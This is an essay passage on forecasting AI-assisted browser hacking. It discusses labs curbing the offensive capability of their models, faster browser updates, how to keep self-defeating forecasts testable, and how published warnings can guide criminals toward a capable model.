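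Warnings about misuse can also lead people to prevent it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, after months of concern about AI-assisted hacking, Z.ai delayed releasing its weights and Moonshot reduced the offensive ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it. Firefox and Chrome moved to weekly updates. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed a flaw that Ament and colleagues had reported and that their latest attacks depended on. If there are few browser attacks in 2027, these warnings may be part of the reason.

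Forecasters could use that argument to excuse any failed forecast, so they have to limit it in advance. They can make two predictions, such as 50 large thefts through browsers if updates stay monthly and 10 if they become weekly. They can also score the stages separately. Faster updates don't change the date when a downloadable model can build an exploit, so better defences can't excuse a wrong forecast of that date. Attempts should also rise before successes do. If attackers try far more often and still fail, defences probably worked, but if they hardly try, the forecast was wrong about what they wanted or could do.

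Forecasts can also increase misuse. Criminals can learn which model to download from a detailed warning that a free model can break into browsers, much as millions of people learned from Musk's post what Grok would do. Ament and colleagues published their results two days after Mozilla fixed the flaw they had reported.
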